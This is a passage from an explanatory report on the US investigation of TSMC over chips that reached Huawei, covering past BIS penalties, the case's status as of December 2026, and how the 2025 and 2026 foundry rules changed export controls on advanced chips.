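| Company and year of penalty | Value of transactions | BIS penalty | Penalty as share of value | Same share of $500 million |
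|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate, 2023 | $1.1 billion | $300 million | 27% | $136 million |
| GlobalFoundries, 2024 | $17.1 million | $500,000 | 3% | $15 million |
| Cadence, 2025 | $45.3 million | $95 million | 210% | $1 billion (limited to twice the value) |
| Exyte, 2026 | $2.8 million | $1.5 million | 54% | $268 million |
| Applied Materials, 2026 | $126 million | $252 million | 200% | $1 billion |
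| Bosch, 2026 | $72.4 million | $36.2 million | 50% | $250 million |

Cadence's share exceeds 200% partly because the $45.3 million leaves out two later violations that the penalty also covered.

Seagate, an American maker of hard disk drives, kept selling to Huawei after the 2020 rule took effect. When BIS announced Seagate's penalty, it stressed that the company's two competitors had publicly stopped such sales. Nobody has accused TSMC of such open defiance, yet Seagate paid only about a quarter of the value of its sales to Huawei. BIS estimated that this was still more than twice Seagate's profit on those sales.

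GlobalFoundries, the only other foundry in the table, paid a very small penalty for shipping wafers to a listed subsidiary of the Chinese foundry SMIC, according to Supply Chain Dive. The case is too small to be much of a guide. Exyte, a German company, paid far more in proportion. Troutman Pepper Locke noted that Exyte had disclosed the matter voluntarily, that the goods were low-risk, and that distributors of one of its Chinese subsidiaries had made the transfers. Its case suggests that a company several steps away from the final recipient can still face a substantial fine.

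Applied Materials had shipped ion implantation equipment to its Korean subsidiary for assembly, and from there to the listed Chinese customer. Its fine was twice the value of the goods, the legal maximum, according to BIS (2026). The case shows that the current administration is willing to impose the maximum fine. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had promised "a dramatic increase in enforcement and fines" in March 2025.

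Bosch is probably the best comparison. Like TSMC, it manufactured abroad, its products reached Huawei, and it went to the authorities itself. According to BIS (2026), it filed a voluntary self-disclosure and cooperated with the investigation. Holland & Knight (2026) noted that the penalty was exactly half the value of the exports. BIS suspended about a tenth of it to account for profits that Bosch gave up in a parallel settlement with the Justice Department. But Bosch's sensors were much less sensitive technology than AI processors, so TSMC could not count on the same ratio. If BIS did credit TSMC's disclosure, a penalty of a few hundred million dollars would be more in line with past cases than $1 billion.

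TSMC might worry more about losing access to US-controlled goods than about a fine. Its factories depend on American equipment, so a ban that took effect would do far more damage than the largest fine discussed so far. A fine of $1 billion would equal about 1% of its expected revenue for 2024. Thompson Hine's *BIS Imposes $300 Million Civil Penalty Related to Exports to Huawei* (2023) reported that Seagate's settlement also required several years of audits and included a five-year ban on receiving US-controlled goods, which BIS suspended. Applied Materials accepted a similar suspended ban of three years.

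### The case as of December 2026

TSMC described the matter to shareholders in its annual reports for 2024 and 2025, without naming Sophgo or Huawei in either. In the 2024 report, it said it had notified the US and Taiwanese authorities in October 2024 that one type of customer chip "might have been diverted to a restricted entity". It said it had been cooperating with their requests for information since then, and that there was "no assurance" they would find its business in compliance with export law. TSMC repeated this almost word for word in the 2025 report and mentioned no settlement.

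In the later report, TSMC makes one significant addition, a warning that export controls often depend on performance characteristics that foundries "may not be able to verify independently". TSMC says it could be found in violation if it shipped a customer's product without a licence and the product turned out to be controlled. The 2024 report concentrated on the diversion of chips after sale. The new passage fits a charge under the chip rule much better, but it may simply reflect the new duties that BIS placed on foundries in 2025. It does not reveal what investigators have told the company.

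The US does not appear to have fined TSMC $1 billion, although some web pages state that it has. Those claims seem to come from misreadings of a Reuters report that such a fine was possible. When BIS announced the Applied Materials penalty in February 2026, it described the penalty as its second-highest ever. Only Seagate's was higher, so BIS cannot have fined TSMC $1 billion before then. No settlement, order or charge against TSMC has come to light since. In a joint statement on another chip investigation, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said on 16 November that export penalties had reached "new highs", but did not mention TSMC.

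The case may be further along than the public knows, because TSMC could already have received a proposed charging letter from BIS. BIS usually begins by sending the company this letter, which sets out the alleged violations and gives it 30 days to respond. In the Applied Materials and Bosch cases, BIS published the letter together with the final settlement.

The delay is not unusual. BIS settled with Bosch 21 months after the last illegal shipment, with Applied Materials after about three and a half years, and with Cadence after more than four. TSMC's last shipment to Sophgo was about 26 months ago. Washington has continued to deal with TSMC in the meantime. In March 2025, TSMC announced at the White House that it would invest a further $100 billion in the United States. The Commerce Department later granted TSMC's factory in Nanjing, China, an annual licence to receive American equipment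 after an earlier authorisation expired in December 2025. In January 2026, the US and Taiwan reached a trade agreement that promised favourable tariff treatment to Taiwanese chipmakers investing in America. It is not known whether any of this has affected the investigation.

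## What the case showed about export controls, and how the rules for foundries changed

While officials looked into TSMC's past shipments, BIS changed the rules for every foundry that makes advanced chips, first in January 2025 and again in November 2026. BIS issued the January rule on the same day it blacklisted Sophgo, and it called the blacklisting the "Foundry Entity List rule", but its explanation of the January rule did not mention Sophgo.

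### Where the earlier controls failed

The 2023 rules left foundries relying on what customers told them about a chip's speed. For a die the size of the 910B's, the density limit is a TPP of about 3,940, or 246 trillion 16-bit operations per second. CSET put the 910B4 at 280 trillion. A customer who understated that figure by an eighth would have moved the die out of 3A090.a into a lower category, where notifying BIS could be enough.

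The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had given foundries one test that depended less on the customer's word, a warning sign for products with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors, but the threshold was too high. Nvidia's A100, which TSMC also makes on a 7-nanometre process, has 54.2 billion transistors on 826 square millimetres. At the same density, the 910B's compute die would have about 44 billion, so it would have fallen below the threshold even if TSMC had counted every transistor and known about the memory. In January 2025 BIS acknowledged that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could exceed the performance limits, and that the warning sign did not cover them.

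TSMC argues that a foundry cannot see where its chips end up and cannot always verify how they perform. BIS largely accepted the point about performance, writing that contracts may forbid a foundry from analysing a customer's design file and that judging performance from the file is difficult anyway. The point about where chips end up is weaker, because the chip rule applied regardless of who the chips were for.

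Heim's objection that TSMC should not have made such a design for any Chinese company doesn't depend on the chip's exact performance. The size of the die and Sophgo's modest product range were reason enough to ask questions. Under BIS practice, a company that cannot resolve a warning sign should ask the agency for an opinion or apply for a licence. TSMC's argument explains how it could have misjudged the die, but not why it would have gone ahead without asking BIS, if it did.

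The Entity List didn't block Sophgo's orders, because Sophgo wasn't on it. PowerAIR, the Singapore company that TSMC dropped in January 2025, had existed for 16 months before BIS listed it, and setting up a replacement takes much less time than that. BIS wrote that it had seen "persistent efforts" to get around both the chip controls and the Entity List through intermediaries and shell companies. A Chinese buyer needed a licence for a die of this class even if it wasn't on the list, but the chip control relied on the customer's figures and the list relied on its name, so one dishonest customer could evade both.

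A commercial laboratory, not a regulator, found the diversion. Chinese companies had been buying the 910B since 2023. Identifying a die inside a sealed package requires obtaining the product, and US officials may have been investigating without saying so publicly. But no rule required foundries to tell BIS when a Chinese designer ordered very large dies in bulk, so the agency had no routine way to notice such orders.

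### The foundry due diligence rule of January 2025

BIS based the new rule on facts a foundry can check. The foundry knows which process it is using, and it can determine the number of transistors with help from whoever packages the chip.

The rule took effect on 16 January 2025, and companies had to comply from 31 January. It covers logic chips, which process data rather than store it, if the foundry makes them at the 16/14-nanometre node or below. It also covers any logic chip with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind that most foundries adopted at about that node. When a foundry or a packaging and test company wants to ship such a chip, BIS presumes that it belongs in 3A090.a and is meant for a data centre. The company must then follow all the rules for 3A090.a chips, unless it can overcome the presumption in one of three ways:

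- BIS has approved the designer, or the designer qualifies as "authorised".
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China, Macau and other places under a US arms embargo, and attests that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company on BIS's approved list packages the chip and makes the same attestation.

BIS began with 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and the Taiwanese companies MediaTek and Realtek. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China cannot be approved. Authorised status was a temporary category for designers based in Taiwan or certain partner countries, with no Chinese parent, that agreed to give the foundry information about themselves. They could hold this status without applying for approval until 13 April 2026. After that, a designer would have to apply, and its authorised status would end 180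 days later. BIS moved the date to 31 December 2026 in *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026), to give designers more time to apply and itself more time to process the applications.

For the other two routes, BIS defined a simple approximation for each die:

transistor count = transistors the process can fit per square millimetre × die area in square millimetres

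The limit applies to the total transistor count of the finished package. For products without HBM, it rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. A customer cannot lower the count by declaring a slower clock speed, because the foundry knows both numbers in the formula.

BIS also named 24 approved packaging companies, including TSMC. It therefore accepted TSMC's own transistor counts about three months after learning that TSMC's dies were in Huawei's processors. The decision is understandable, because TSMC's possible failure was in finding out who was behind an order, and nobody doubts its ability to count transistors.

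A foundry that makes presumed or actual 3A090.a chips for an authorised designer must also complete a questionnaire about the customer and report to BIS every quarter. The questionnaire asks whether the designer is a legitimate business and whether it, or anyone else in the deal, appears on a US restricted list. It also covers general warning signs, such as a freight forwarder named as the final destination or a party that seems to be overpaying. If the foundry cannot resolve a "yes" answer, it must investigate further before going ahead. The reports contain the completed questionnaire, the designer's name and address, the products and the quantities sold. The first report was due on 31 May 2025.

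From these reports, BIS would have learned about large orders from, say, a new designer in Taiwan, but not about most orders from Chinese designers. Chinese designers could not be authorised, so the foundry did not have to report their chips if the chips met the transistor limit.

### A Sophgo-type order under the rule

Suppose that in February 2025 a Chinese designer that was not on any blacklist had asked TSMC to make the 910B's compute die and send the wafers to a packaging company in China. The process is 7 nanometres, so the presumption would have applied regardless of the chip's performance. The designer could not have been approved or authorised, because it was headquartered in China. TSMC would not have been doing the packaging, and none of the approved packaging companies was headquartered in China, so nobody could have given a valid attestation.

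The designer might then offer to use an approved packaging company. That would not help, because the die has about 44 billion transistors at the A100's density, and the rule's formula would give at least as many, since it uses the highest density the process allows. TSMC would have to apply for a licence, which BIS would probably refuse, even if TSMC did not know that Huawei was involved.

A better-disguised order might still have succeeded. A front company in Taiwan that hid its Chinese parent could have passed as an authorised designer, and nobody would have had to count the transistors in its chips. The questionnaire and quarterly reports would then have been the main safeguards. A Singapore company like PowerAIR could not have used this route, because Singapore is not a qualifying country, but it could still have ordered chips with fewer than 30 billion transistors.

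### From doubts about enforcement to the November 2026 rule

BIS had designed the foundry rule to work with the AI Diffusion Rule, published a day earlier, which required licences for powerful AI chips worldwide. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* described the two as working together to close off China's access to advanced computing. In May 2025, after protests from industry and US allies, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.

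BIS did not withdraw the foundry rule, but the announcement made its reach uncertain. Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) noted "a lack of clarity" about which parts of the AI Diffusion Rule were still valid. The uncertainty mattered less for shipments to China, where powerful AI chips had needed a licence since 2022, than for shipments to a country like Malaysia, where the licence requirement came from the rule that BIS had said it would not enforce. BIS was still treating the foundry rule as in force in April 2026, when it extended the deadline for designers.

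In June 2026 a group of senators called for the government to extend the controls to Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries. On 6 August Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, called on the government to enforce the foundry rule so that "chipmakers conduct adequate due diligence on their customers", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*. His letter shows that a senior member of the president's own party was not satisfied with BIS's enforcement of the rule, though it doesn't prove that BIS had neglected it.

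The next change came in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule that took effect on 19 November. Most of it concerns data centres abroad that rent computing power to Chinese companies. It also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule and removed the transistor-count routes for many designers. According to a Korean trade newspaper report, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), these routes are now closed to any designer whose location or ultimate parent is in China, Russia or another country in the same US risk groups, and to designers from Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion.

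The categories of approved and authorised designers remain, but no Chinese company can join either, so a foundry now generally needs a licence to make any advanced logic chip for a Chinese designer. The stated purpose is to stop Chinese investors from setting up front companies in South-East Asia and splitting AI processors into chips that each stay under the transistor limit. In January 2025 BIS thought it "very unlikely" that a chip under the limit was an advanced AI chip, but it no longer relies on that judgement for Chinese designers.

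The table compares how the rules treat four kinds of order for a 7-nanometre chip.

| Order | Rules of October 2023 | From 31 January 2025 | From 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 910B-class die for a Chinese designer | Licence required, but the foundry relies on the customer's performance figures | Licence required whatever the customer declares | Licence required whatever the customer declares |
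| Chip under 30 billion transistors for a Chinese designer | No licence if the declared performance is low enough | No licence if the foundry or an approved packaging company confirms the count | Licence required |
| The same chip for a Singapore designer | No licence if the declared performance is low enough | No licence if the foundry or an approved packaging company confirms the count | Usually a licence, unless BIS has approved the designer |
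| 910B-class die for a front company in Taiwan with a hidden Chinese parent | Can succeed if nobody discovers the parent | Can succeed if nobody discovers the parent, but the foundry must vet the company and report the sales | Can still succeed if nobody discovers the parent |

### TSMC's response and the cost to ordinary chips

TSMC told staff to halt affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer obtained a US licence, according to two people cited by Reuters (*TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*, The Straits Times, 2026). Chinese designers can generally still order chips at 28 and 40 nanometres if they do not use HBM or advanced packaging. TSMC said it would comply with the new regulations and did not comment on market rumours.

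The same guidance calls for closer checks on where customers operate, who owns them, who packages their chips and how the goods travel. The checks also cover overseas subsidiaries and intermediaries, including those in Taiwan, the United States, Europe and Japan. They may turn out to matter as much as the halt, because counting a chip's transistors does not reveal whether the customer has a hidden Chinese parent.

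Another source told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7-nanometre process until 19 November, though Reuters could not verify the arrangements. This is surprising, since the November 2024 letter had reportedly stopped TSMC from making AI chips for China at that node. The January 2025 rule may partly explain this access. It spared items that BIS had exempted, during the previous twelve months, from licence requirements imposed by such letters, so BIS may have allowed particular chips after reviewing them.

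Samsung also suspended some shipments. *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단* (박, 2026) summarised a Financial Times report that named ByteDance and Baidu's chip unit Kunlun as Samsung customers. The suspension did not affect all of their chips, and its size is unknown.

The rule also covers many chips that are not meant for data centres. Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, notes that the 16- and 14-nanometre processes are a decade old and that the new controls threaten chips for smartphones, televisions and cars. Xiaomi's XRING O1, a phone processor that TSMC made on a 3-nanometre process in 2025, has 19 billion transistors by Xiaomi's count. Under the January 2025 rule, TSMC could have shipped it without a licence once an approved packaging company confirmed the transistor count. A similar order now needs a licence, and moving a modern phone processor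 back to 28 nanometres is impractical because the chip would be much larger and use far more power.

An industry source told the Financial Times that Washington would probably license consumer phone chips, but that waiting for the licences could seriously disrupt production. Companies had little time to prepare because BIS filed the rule only three days before it took effect. Shipments already on their way had a conditional 30-day grace period, according to Morrison Foerster.

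The new rule also hurts some companies outside China. 이 reported that smaller designers without BIS approval were the main users of the transistor-count routes. Such designers in the five newly restricted countries have now lost those routes, and the six Korean companies among the 24 approved packaging companies could lose work as a result. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still soften the rule, for instance by exempting phone chips below a certain size. The rule would then again rely partly on technical thresholds, but a foundry can verify a die's size much more easily than its speed.

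### Taiwan's own controls

TSMC must also follow Taiwanese export law. In June 2025 Taiwan's International Trade Administration added Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted buyers, and Taiwanese companies now need a permit to send them strategic high-tech goods. The listing gave Taipei its own legal grounds for blocking a sale to Huawei. However, a buyer who orders in another company's name can evade it as easily as the US Entity List.

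In October 2026 the Taiwanese government was reportedly planning criminal penalties for export control violations. The penalties would give companies and their managers a stronger reason to investigate suspicious orders, especially from front companies in Taiwan, where the authorities can examine ownership records and question directors more easily than BIS can.
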